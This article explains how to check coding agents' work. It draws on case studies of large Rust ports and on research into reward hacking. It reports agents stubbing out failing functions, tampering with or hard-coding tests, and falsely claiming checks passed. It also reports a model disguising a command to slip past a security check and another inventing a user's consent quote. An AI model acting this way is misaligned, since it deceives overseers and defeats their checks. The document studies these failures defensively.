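A reviewer can nearly always find something else to suggest, and a coding agent that accepts every suggestion may damage working code. The following procedure draws on UT Austin's course slides and Anthropic's documentation.

1. **Freeze the change.** Have Claude commit all its work, including new files, and give the reviewer that commit. If the code changes during the review, some findings may refer to lines that no longer exist.
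2. **Give the reviewer the request, but not the writer's diagnosis.** If Claude explains that the list of month lengths was the only cause of the bug, the reviewer may check the list and stop there. The small difference between Song's fresh and continued sessions means that the evidence for this step is thin, but it costs nothing. The description of a pull request often contains the diagnosis, so leave that out too.
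3. **Let the reviewer run the code but not edit it.** OpenAI found that access to the repository and the ability to run code helped its reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. A command can also change files, so the reviewer should work in its own copy of the project.
4. **Demand evidence for every finding.** Anthropic requires its internal reviewers to write a proof that a finding is valid. For a bug, that could be an input that produces the wrong result. For a design rule, it could be the rule and the line that breaks it.
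5. **Have the writer answer each finding once.** It can fix the problem, investigate further, reject the finding with evidence, or simply acknowledge a trivial point. Numbering the findings makes a missing answer easy to spot.
6. **Limit the rounds.** Two or three are usually enough. After the first, the reviewer should look only at whether the serious problems are gone and whether the repairs caused new ones. A fresh session is safer for this, given how badly repeated reviews did in Song's experiment.

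For the booking form, the request to the reviewer might be:

```text
Review the latest commit against the request in request.md.
You may read any file and run `make check`. Do not edit anything.
For each problem, give the file and line, an input or a written
rule that proves it, and what should happen instead.
Leave out matters of taste. If you find nothing, say so.
```

Severity labels are a poor substitute for this evidence. In Song's experiment, the models from other companies labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

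If the reviewer reports that booking 29 February 2028 crashes the program, Claude can make that booking, see the crash, fix the code and add the case to the test suite so that later test runs will check it. But if the reviewer also says the next year's reminder should go out on 1 March instead of 28 February, neither agent has evidence for its choice. Another round of review wouldn't settle the question, so it should go to the hotel.

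## Checking work that runs for days

An agent working through a weekend can't ask the hotel about its reminders until Monday, so it has to leave that part undone or pick a date and carry on. Suppose it is rewriting the whole booking program and on Friday night starts storing dates without a time zone. By Sunday the prices, reminders and monthly reports all depend on those dates, and the tests the agent wrote on Saturday pass only if dates are stored that way. A programmer watching on a weekday might have noticed within the hour, when only one file needed changing.

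A check that is good enough for an afternoon's work may be too weak for a run that lasts a week, because more steps mean more chances for a serious mistake. As a rough example with invented numbers, if each step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing none. If the agent runs a check after each step that catches nine in ten mistakes, and repairs what it catches, the chance rises to 90%. With the same check, the chance drops back to 37% over 1,000 steps, and the check would have to catch 99 in 100 mistakes to restore the 90%.

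The context window also fills many times during a run this long, and the agent may lose the reason for a decision made days earlier. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) recommends keeping a file outside the conversation that lists what the agent has tried, what passed and what is still open.

When nobody is supervising the run, the check also has to determine when the agent stops. The agent may stop with half the work done if the check is too easy to pass, but if the check can never pass, the agent keeps spending money until it reaches its retry limit.

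### From writing prompts to writing loops

In January Cherny treated long tasks as a special case and offered three ways to check or continue them. By June long tasks had become his normal way of working. Osmani quotes him as saying that he no longer prompts Claude because he has loops running that do so. "My job is to write loops", he says. A loop here is a small system that finds work, hands it to an agent, checks the result, records it and picks the next task.

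At a Fortune conference that month, Cherny said that another Claude does the prompting in most Claude Code sessions. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning. He often woke to pull requests that Claude had thought of on its own, "verified end to end" and with screenshots. The article doesn't include how many of them he rejects, which would be the best clue to how reliable that verification is.

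In the summer, the day after Anthropic released the model Opus 5, Cherny spoke at an event run by Y Combinator. Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026), a Chinese translation of the talk, gives his recipe for a task: state the goal, the constraints and the standard for calling the work complete. The agent also needs a way to tell whether it has met the standard. For the booking site, a request might read:

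```text
Goal: rewrite the booking program in Rust.
Constraints: leave tests/ and the price list alone. Keep every web address.
Done when: `make check` passes, and the old and new programs give the
same confirmation for all 10,000 bookings in samples/.
Keep a list in PROGRESS.md of what works, what fails and what the
hotel has to decide.
```

The last instruction follows Osmani's advice rather than Cherny's.

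Cherny now gives less advice on how Claude should work. He said that Opus 5 can run for days or weeks without `/goal` or similar tools. He also advised users to delete their skills and hooks every six months and restore only what the model turns out to need. That makes sense for a hook that corrects an older model's habits, but less sense for one that runs the tests. A team that tries this should at least keep CI.

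Cherny also mentioned a rewrite involving the programming language Swift that had been running for more than two weeks and wasn't finished. It was evidence that the model could keep working for that long, but not yet evidence of the result's quality.

Osmani is intrigued by loops but has reservations. A loop that suits someone with unlimited tokens may be too expensive for someone who pays for each one. He also warns that when a loop runs unattended, no one is watching when it makes mistakes. He would have a second agent check the first one's work, but says that even then "done" is "a claim and not a proof". Running more agents doesn't help once they produce more than a person can review.

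### Four projects with different checks

Published accounts of long projects differ most in what told the agents whether their work was right.

| Project | Main check | Amount of work | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | A large test suite that already existed | 535,496 lines translated | 11 days to the merge | About $165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent software, from TypeScript to Rust | Automated tests and human review, one piece at a time | More than 800,000 lines written | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 |
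| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine, to Rust | Identical output from the old and new code | About 25,000 lines written | Two weeks | Not published |
| AICode, a change to a core feature | A specification the agent wrote beforehand | 189 files changed | Three days | $2,430 |

The port of part of the Ladybird web browser had the simplest check, a strict differential test. The developer, quoted in Willison (2026), required the two versions to produce the same output byte for byte. This project was also the most closely supervised, because the developer chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

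### Bun and its existing tests

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was tired of memory bugs that kept crashing the Zig version, and that Rust's compiler would reject many of them. A rewrite seemed possible because Bun's tests were in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results.

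None of these tests could help until the new code ran. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude saved the result as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, with up to 64 agents working at once. When they had translated everything, nothing worked. Sumner then took the agents through a series of checks:

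1. **The compiler.** It reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents shared out and fixed.
2. **Starting the program.** Bun crashed immediately, so the agents repaired that first.
3. **Individual commands.** The agents worked through Bun's commands, such as the one that runs tests.
4. **Test files.** They ran about 100 at a time and fixed the failures.
5. **The whole suite in CI.** It ran on six combinations of operating system and processor. Two days after the first run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

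At each stage the agents worked from a list of specific failures, which is much easier than judging whether half a million lines are right. Two reviewing agents also examined each change. They saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The compiler had accepted code that gave a library a piece of memory for later use and then immediately freed that memory, but one reviewer caught the mistake.

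About two minutes into the main run, one agent used a Git command that set aside uncommitted work in the folder all the agents shared, and another used one that discards it. Sumner banned both commands. Later, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile without errors. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Some of Bun's stress tests also used up the computer's disk space and crashed it several times.

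Sumner's policy was to fix the process that wrote the faulty code instead of fixing the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, looking for problems and changing the loops. But the agents sometimes worked alone. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while Sumner's team slept.

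Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. He also tried some commands himself and read much of the Rust code alongside the original Zig. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed.

Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent the agents chose is left out of the version users get, along with any code inside it. One assertion contained a function call that updated the list of files to reload, so the released program stopped updating the list, though the debugging version still worked. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about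 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit. None of the more than a million comparisons had included a project that large.

Eleven days was also only the time to the merge, on 14 May. Sumner wrote in July that he had been confident enough by then to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. By the time of his account, almost eight weeks later, the work after the merge included:

- 11 rounds of automated security review, with repairs.
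- Continuous testing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs it had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.
- Continued work on the roughly 4% of the Rust code that sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't rule out memory errors.

The new version was available to Bun's users only as a preview, although Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June. Willison confirmed that Claude Code was using it by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy on his computer. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB.

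Shorter versions of this story leave out much of the checking. Lichtenberg's report of the June conference says the port took six days and used Opus 4.8, but Sumner says it took 11 days and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. In Huxiu's summary of the summer talk, a single prompt drove the whole port. Sumner describes about 50 workflows, each a loop with its own task and reviewers, and says he kept adjusting them. His account is the one to trust because he did the work and published the details. Someone who believed the single-prompt version might leave an agent alone for 11 days and expect the same result.

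### Copilot, one piece at a time

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents to Rust in stages, whereas Sumner translated everything at once and accepted that nothing would work for days. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub split the work into 128 pull requests and linked the old and new code so that they could run together. It used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

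Replacing a program piece by piece makes it harder for mistakes to build on one another. If a new piece is faulty, the team can find out while most of the program is still the old, familiar code. This approach requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, which is why Sumner decided against it. The Copilot port also took about nine times as long as Bun's 11 days, but the programs and the people's other duties differed too much for the comparison to measure the method's effect on speed.

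Stephen Toub, who drove the port, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, compared with roughly 150 for those Cherny counted in December, so even a careful reviewer would have depended heavily on the tests.

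### A change that no existing test could settle

In all three ports, the old program showed what the new one should do. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a task without such a guide. AICode, the coding agent that Abenhaïm's company distributes, runs inside a code editor and has 717,725 lines of its own code. When a user closed the panel that showed a request, the request stopped. Abenhaïm wanted it to continue and to reappear when the user reopened the panel, with no text lost or repeated.

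AICode already had a large test suite, which could show whether the change broke something else. It had no tests for the new behaviour, because that behaviour didn't exist. The agent wrote some as it went along, but they could only reflect its own understanding of the task. Abenhaïm therefore used a written specification as the main check:

1. The agent, running an OpenAI model, wrote a specification of the change from his description. He skimmed it.
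2. In 14 further sessions, the agent compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it about 85 times. The number of files it covered grew from 110 to 160. When a session found nothing to correct, Abenhaïm froze the text.
3. The agent wrote the code in just over two hours. It first refused, on the grounds that a half-finished change would break the program, and Abenhaïm agreed to divide the work into three parts.
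4. A separate session fixed the compiler errors and failing unit tests in under an hour.
5. In 17 more sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected the code. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row found nothing.

Nobody reviewed the code, and nobody ran the program until step 5 was over. These are the corrections from that step:

| Cycle | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th | 12th | 13th | 14th | 15th | 16th | 17th |
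|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total so far | 10 | 22 | 31 | 52 | 54 | 61 | 69 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 98 | 102 | 106 | 116 | 116 | 116 |

Abenhaïm says the process converged. The later cycles did find fewer problems on the whole, but the numbers didn't fall steadily. Cycle 5 found only two, and someone who stopped there because the code seemed nearly finished would have missed 62 later corrections, more than half the total. After five quiet cycles, cycle 15 found ten, and the next found none. The late jump is hard to interpret because the counts don't separate serious defects from trivial ones, or original defects from those introduced by earlier corrections.

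Two empty cycles are also weaker evidence than they seem. If five defects remain and each audit has a 30% chance of finding any given one, two audits in a row will miss all five only 3% of the time. But defects that survive 15 audits are probably hard to find. If the chance of finding each is 10%, two audits will miss all five 35% of the time. Both figures assume the audits are independent, but Song's experiment suggests that repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same errors.

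Abenhaïm froze the specification after one session produced no corrections, though the session before had produced eight. The specification was still incomplete, since the finished change touched 189 files, 29 more than it had listed. An error in the specification would have been worse than a missing file, because the agent would have spent 17 cycles making the code match the error.

The result does seem to work. Abenhaïm found no bug when he first ran the program or in about 30 later sessions, and the older tests still passed. But 30 sessions without a bug are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a bug that appears in nearly one session in ten. This matters because the task involved many timing problems, such as a user closing the panel at the exact moment new text arrives, and timing bugs can stay hidden for a long time.

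Still, the method is worth considering when no test can show whether a change is correct. It gave each new session a fixed text to compare the code with, and $2,430 is little for a change that Abenhaïm thought would normally require a rewrite. A team that copies it should run the program much earlier. An end-to-end test that closes and reopens a panel while text is arriving would have checked the main requirement directly, and the agent could have run it after every cycle.

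### How far the cases carry over

Each of these accounts describes one project, and nobody repeated the work without the check, so they cannot show how much the check improved the result, let alone whether it doubled or tripled the quality. Sumner's figure of about a year for three engineers to port Bun by hand is only an informed estimate.

The people in charge were also unusually well prepared. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, which is why Lichtenberg warns against basing a business strategy on Sumner's results. Abenhaïm wrote every part of AICode with the same method. Both had an interest in a good outcome, since Sumner's employer sells the model he used and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. Both published enough detail for others to examine their work, and Abenhaïm released more than 1,500 pages, mostly session logs.

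Gergely says another team repeating the Bun port would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Many companies have old programs with few tests and nobody who knows the code well. For them, the first long job to give an agent may be writing tests that record what the old program does.

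A project can start without existing tests. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI spent five months building a product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and the CI set-up. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The product had daily users inside the company, so people were finding faults that Codex's own tests had missed.

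People are also more likely to publish accounts of success than accounts of failure. Scott Chacon of the software company GitButler is an exception. He set out to rewrite in Rust the program most developers use to track code changes, Git. He thought he could write instructions, run a group of agents in loops and finish in a few days. He found that "it does not work that way", although the project eventually reached a milestone worth announcing.

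## How work can pass the check and still be wrong

All 19 known regressions in the Rust version of Bun got past a test suite that makes nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Those tests were sound but couldn't cover everything. Other wrong work passes because of what the agent misunderstood, what it did to the tests, or what it wrote in its report. The booking form could go wrong in each of these ways:

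| Cause | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover too little | They try only 2028, and the form accepts 29 February in every year | The program fails on an input or in a situation that no test includes |
| The agent wrote the code and the test from the same misunderstanding | Both treat 2100 as a leap year | The test passes at once, but an outside source such as a calendar disagrees |
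| The agent weakened the test, or wrote code for that case alone | It deletes the 2027 case, or hard-codes the answer for 2027 | Test files have changed, or the code works only on the tested inputs |
| The agent reported a check it didn't run | It writes "all tests pass" after running only the date tests | The session transcript contains no such command |
| The check was right but didn't capture the request | The hotel wanted date rules that its other programs could use, and the agent wrote them into the web page | Every test passes, but nobody can use the result as intended |

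### Tests that miss the fault

Checks often miss security flaws, because a program can do everything its users ask and still be insecure. Compagna (2026), of Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks based on real security fixes. The code passed the functional tests, which check that a program does its job, on 59.8% of tasks, but passed the security tests on only 19.0%. At least two thirds of the working programs therefore failed the security tests, and a team that ran only functional tests would have accepted them.

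One remedy is held-out tests, which the agent can't see or run while it works. CI or a person runs them at the end, so the agent can't write code just to pass them. Somebody still has to think of the cases the visible tests miss. If the agent gets the failures back to fix, the tests are no longer held out.

Hidden tests can also be unfair. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined coding tasks used to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Some tests checked functions that had nothing to do with the request, and others passed only if the output contained a spelling mistake. Before blaming the agent for failing a hidden test, a team should make sure that the request asked for the behavior being tested.

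### One misunderstanding in the code and the test

If an agent writes code on the assumption that every fourth year is a leap year, the code will accept 29 February 2100, and the agent may also write a test that requires this. The test will pass even though 2100 is not a leap year. Tests written by the agent can't correct a wrong assumption that it used for both the code and the tests. Writing the test first doesn't solve this, because seeing it fail shows only that it can fail, not that its expected answer is right.

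The expected answers should come from somewhere else, such as the hotel's own examples, a trusted calendar or the old program. A fresh session can also write tests from the request without seeing the code. But it may share the misunderstanding, since two runs of the same model tend to miss the same errors.

A separate tester can fail in other ways. When the Qwen Team had agents grade whole programs, some repaired the program before grading it, which hid the faults. Others ran the tests that came with the program instead of writing their own, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. Revised instructions raised the grader's accuracy at picking the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed set lowered it to 59.6%.

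### A library that passed every test without being used

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when agents can run good tests that cover only part of the request. They had agents copy a data table from React to Angular, two toolkits for building web pages. Users can sort, select and resize things in the table. The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification, so there was no doubt about how the table should behave. The agents had to deliver a library, meaning code that other programmers can use in their own programs. The instructions explicitly ruled out a single large demo.

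GitHub's Copilot ran both agents, one with the model Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task nine times, three times under each of these conditions:

- It had no access to the researchers' 222 browser tests and had to decide for itself how to check its work. The researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- It could run the tests whenever it liked, but saw only their names and whether they passed. The instructions told it to treat them as an aid and not as the goal.
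- It had the same access without that caution. The instructions told it to fix failures and to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The tests needed a page to act on, so an agent that used them also had to build a demo. In a proper delivery, the demo would get its behaviour from the library. The researchers therefore checked the code in each delivery to see whether the library contained sorting, row selection, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demo used the library's version of each.

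| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Features absent from the library or unused, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the caution | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the caution | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

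Without the browser tests, the agents delivered real libraries that failed between 33 and 74 of them. They had checked their work with unit tests, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and its library failed 33 of the browser tests. The researchers were also slightly lenient when they audited this group, because they didn't count arrow-key navigation as absent from a Claude library that had none of its own.

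Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests used them, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. The other never ran them and scored 161. In seven of the 12, the demo implemented at least one feature that belonged in the library. Sometimes the library had the feature too, but nothing used that version. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 put everything into one 1,758-line file and delivered no library. Its final message still listed standalone table components as part of what it had built.

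To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one run, the demo used the library for resizing, and 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. In another, the demo had its own copy of the resizing code, and all 29 still passed. All tests still passed for each of the twelve features that the audit had classed as present but unused.

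Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating. The tests were fair, the agents couldn't read them, and a correct library would have passed them all. But the tests measured only what the table did on the page. The hotel's shared date rules could fail in the same way, because tests of the booking page can't show whether another program could use the rules.

Claude did best in the study when it had both the tests and the caution, earning full marks and using all four features in every run, so the results are no reason to withhold tests. However, Claude tended to leave out work that no test required when it had access to the tests. All three Claude runs without the tests included unit tests and a file for publishing the library, while none of the six runs with access included either.

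This experiment used one task, with three runs per combination. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of the six runs with access, and Claude did so in two of six. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 by Fisher's exact test). The two sets of instructions differed in several ways, so the caution may not explain Claude's better results. The researchers also had to write the demos for the runs without access, which may have shifted those scores by a few tests.

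The remedy is to test the work by using it as its real user would. A hotel's booking form should be tested in a browser, because that is where customers use it. A library's users are other programmers, so the check should load the library into a small program that the agent didn't write, much as the researchers did for the runs without access. Somebody must first decide how other programs will call the library. A quicker check is to disable the part that supposedly does the work and see whether any test fails.

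### Weakened tests and special cases

An agent can make a test pass without doing the work it is meant to check, which researchers often call reward hacking. The Qwen Team reviewed a model's attempts at coding tasks during training and flagged 30% for fitting the code too closely to tests the model could see, 4% for tampering with tests, and 8% for tampering with the scripts that run them. Attempts flagged for tampering with tests passed 47% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. The team attributes the lower rate to protections it had already added, but it may also be that the model tampered mainly when it was stuck.

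As an alternative to a hook that blocks edits to the test files, Anthropic suggests having a reviewer reject any change that touches them. CI can do the reviewer's part. After committing the agreed tests, the team marks that commit with the tag `tests-agreed`, and CI runs:

```bash
git diff --exit-code tests-agreed -- tests/
```

The command fails if anything in the folder differs from the agreed version. It is useful even with a hook in place, because a hook that runs only when Claude uses its editing tool won't catch a shell command that changes the same file. The agent must not be able to move the tag or change the CI configuration or the settings that decide which tests run.

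A locked test becomes a problem when it is wrong, or when the hotel changes its rules. The agent then can't finish honestly until a person updates the test, and it may try to get around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model, describes such a case. A faulty security check was blocking all of the agent's version-control commands, so the agent rewrote a command in a form the check wouldn't recognise. Another safeguard stopped it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored.

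Agents need a permitted way to say that a test is wrong, and the wording of the task seems to affect whether they use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade gaming the test, but an agent could honestly report it or submit code that failed it. Of the agents that ran GPT-5.6 Luna alone, 7% broke the rule. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents broke it, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

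A `/goal` that asks only for `make check` to succeed sends a similar message. This version leaves room for an honest failure:

```text
/goal `make check` exits 0 and no file in tests/ has changed,
or you have named a test that contradicts request.md and explained why
```

The second ending needs a person to look at the explanation, since an agent could also blame a sound test.

Cheating can spread when agents see each other's work. In Vaid's teams, 94% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 also cheated. It would be sensible to keep rejected code out of the files that other agents read.

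A fresh session may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started without that example. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39%.

Locking the test files doesn't prevent Claude from hard-coding the answer to a particular test, because that doesn't require changing the files. Held-out tests and generated inputs are better at catching this. For example, a form that accepts 29 February only in 2028 will fail when a test enters 29 February 2032. Generated inputs still have to cover a wide enough range, and the rule for checking the results has to be strict enough.

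### Reports of checks that never happened

False reports have become less common in Claude models. Anthropic had another model check training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the agent had done. On tasks the models had in common, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The flagged reports include false claims about things other than tests. Anthropic set a high threshold for flagging, so the real rates are probably higher. If the 0.18% rate also held in ordinary use, somebody running 300 sessions a day would get a clearly false report about every other day.

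The remedy is evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the command's original output in the session transcript. A CI run on the pull request is stronger evidence, because the agent doesn't control it and anyone reviewing the change later can see it. But neither shows that the command tested the right thing. For example, a report that the tests had passed would have been true in the GPT-5.5 run without a library.

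Approvals need the same caution. In another case from Anthropic's monitoring, Fable 5.1 had to get the user's explicit consent before deleting a computing job to free the capacity the job was using. The model met this requirement with a quotation the user had never written. The software should take such approvals directly from the user.

### Whether newer models game tests less

In October 2025, *ImpossibleBench* presented models with coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Stronger models generally cheated more. Later figures for Claude mostly point the other way:

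| Measure | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes in which cheating earned a reward | 0.12% to 0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Training episodes with an attempt to cheat | Up to about 28% | About 20% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |

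The first two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 and count only attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. The last two come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The rates on impossible problems are much higher because an agent can pass them only by cheating, whereas most ordinary tasks can be solved without cheating.

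Successful cheating has become rarer on Anthropic's own tests, but attempts remain common. In November 2026, Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid also cites an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models depends on the test. Compagna reports that Claude Fable 5 cheated a record amount on Endor Labs' tasks, although it was within the low range in Anthropic's figures. When Anthropic tried Mythos 5.1 on new tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, the model gamed about 15% of them.

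Anthropic's figures may also undercount cheating, because the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, may not recognise every trick that a more capable model finds.

### The argument that every fixed check wears out

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check can stay effective as models improve, because a check only approximates what people want. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of the request. A judging model can assess more of it but is easier to fool, and experts are reliable but too slow to check everything. A model trained to pass any of these checks learns to do the work, but it also learns where the check differs from the request. A check can also become useless when every model passes it, because it no longer separates good work from bad.

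The main evidence comes from training the same model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published repair for a bug. The team kept adding newly discovered tricks to the monitor's list. These are averages over three collections of coding tasks:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
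| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests, so someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. In a second experiment, a judge that scored web pages from their code and screenshots gave higher marks for longer code, so models learned to write more of it. A judge that clicked through the page didn't have this problem.

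These results show that training against a weak check can make it unreliable, but not that this happens to every check. The monitor used in training also flagged the suspicious passes, so the 0.6% leaves out any tricks it couldn't detect. The claim about training doesn't automatically apply to a hotel's tests, because using Claude Code on a project doesn't normally train Claude to pass them. Those tests could still become less useful when the hotel switches to a more capable model that can find more loopholes.

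That has happened to Anthropic. It had tested its computer-use training tasks with older models, which missed loopholes that a newer model later found. An audit then flagged around half of the tasks because they rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic later said that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The falling rates for Claude don't refute the Qwen Team, because Anthropic was revising its checks and training throughout.

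The argument would be seriously weakened if someone used the same check on several generations of models, measured the correctness of their work separately, and found that the check still caught as large a share of the mistakes. Some checks may well stay that effective. For example, a strict comparison of two programs' output on fresh inputs is much harder to exploit than a judge's opinion of a web page.

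The hotel can get slightly better software even when the check catches a smaller share of mistakes, if the agent makes fewer of them. In the simple model of retries, an agent that is right 40% of the time, with a check that catches 90% of its mistakes, delivers work that is right 87% of the time. If a newer AI model is right 80% of the time but the same check catches only half of its mistakes, the figure is 89%.

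## Measuring how much checking helps

When the share of correct work rises from 87% to 89%, the share of faulty work falls by about a seventh. The improvement therefore looks larger or smaller depending on which is counted, and Cherny didn't say what he was counting in his "2-3x" figure.

### One improvement, five factors

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right on the first attempt when it can't check its own work, and 90 when it can. A reviewer spends ten minutes on every submission, spots every fault, and spends another twenty minutes explaining what is wrong with each faulty submission. Each resubmission is as likely to be right as the first submission.

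| What the team counts | Without the check | With the check | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks right at the first attempt, of 100 | 80 | 90 | 1.125 |
| Tasks wrong at the first attempt, of 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Corrections per accepted change | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Reviewer's time per accepted change | 17.5 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 1.3 |
| Chance of getting ten tasks in a row right | 11% | 35% | 3.2 |

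Someone who works with an agent all day probably notices the corrections more than the successes, so a ten-point gain in its success rate could honestly seem "two to three times better". The check also makes a bigger relative difference to the chance of getting every task right as the job gets longer. Over twenty tasks, that chance would be more than ten times higher with the check, but still only 12%.

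### Anthropic's ten points

The closest figure Anthropic has published is a gain of up to ten points. Osmani cited it in November 2026 to support verification in coding, writing that a separate grader with a rubric had raised task success by that amount over a standard prompting loop in internal tests of structured file generation.

His link leads to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, which credits the whole hosted service with the gain. Besides letting Claude evaluate its own work, that service decides when to call tools, manages the context window and recovers from errors. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) credited the grading feature alone with a gain of up to ten points. It also reported gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Anthropic doesn't say whether these statements describe the same experiment.

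None of them gives the success rate without the grader, so the ten-point gain can't be converted into a multiple. A rise from 5% to 15% would triple the successes, while a rise from 80% to 90% would halve the failures. "Up to" also means ten points was the best result, and Anthropic says the largest gains came on the hardest problems. The tasks produced files rather than software. The grader also sends faulty work back, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. The figure is compatible with Cherny's claim but doesn't support it.

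### Rereading a patch or running it twice

An extra pass can also achieve nothing. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested several ways of spending more effort on a patch, a set of edits to existing code. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check whether a patch resolves each issue.

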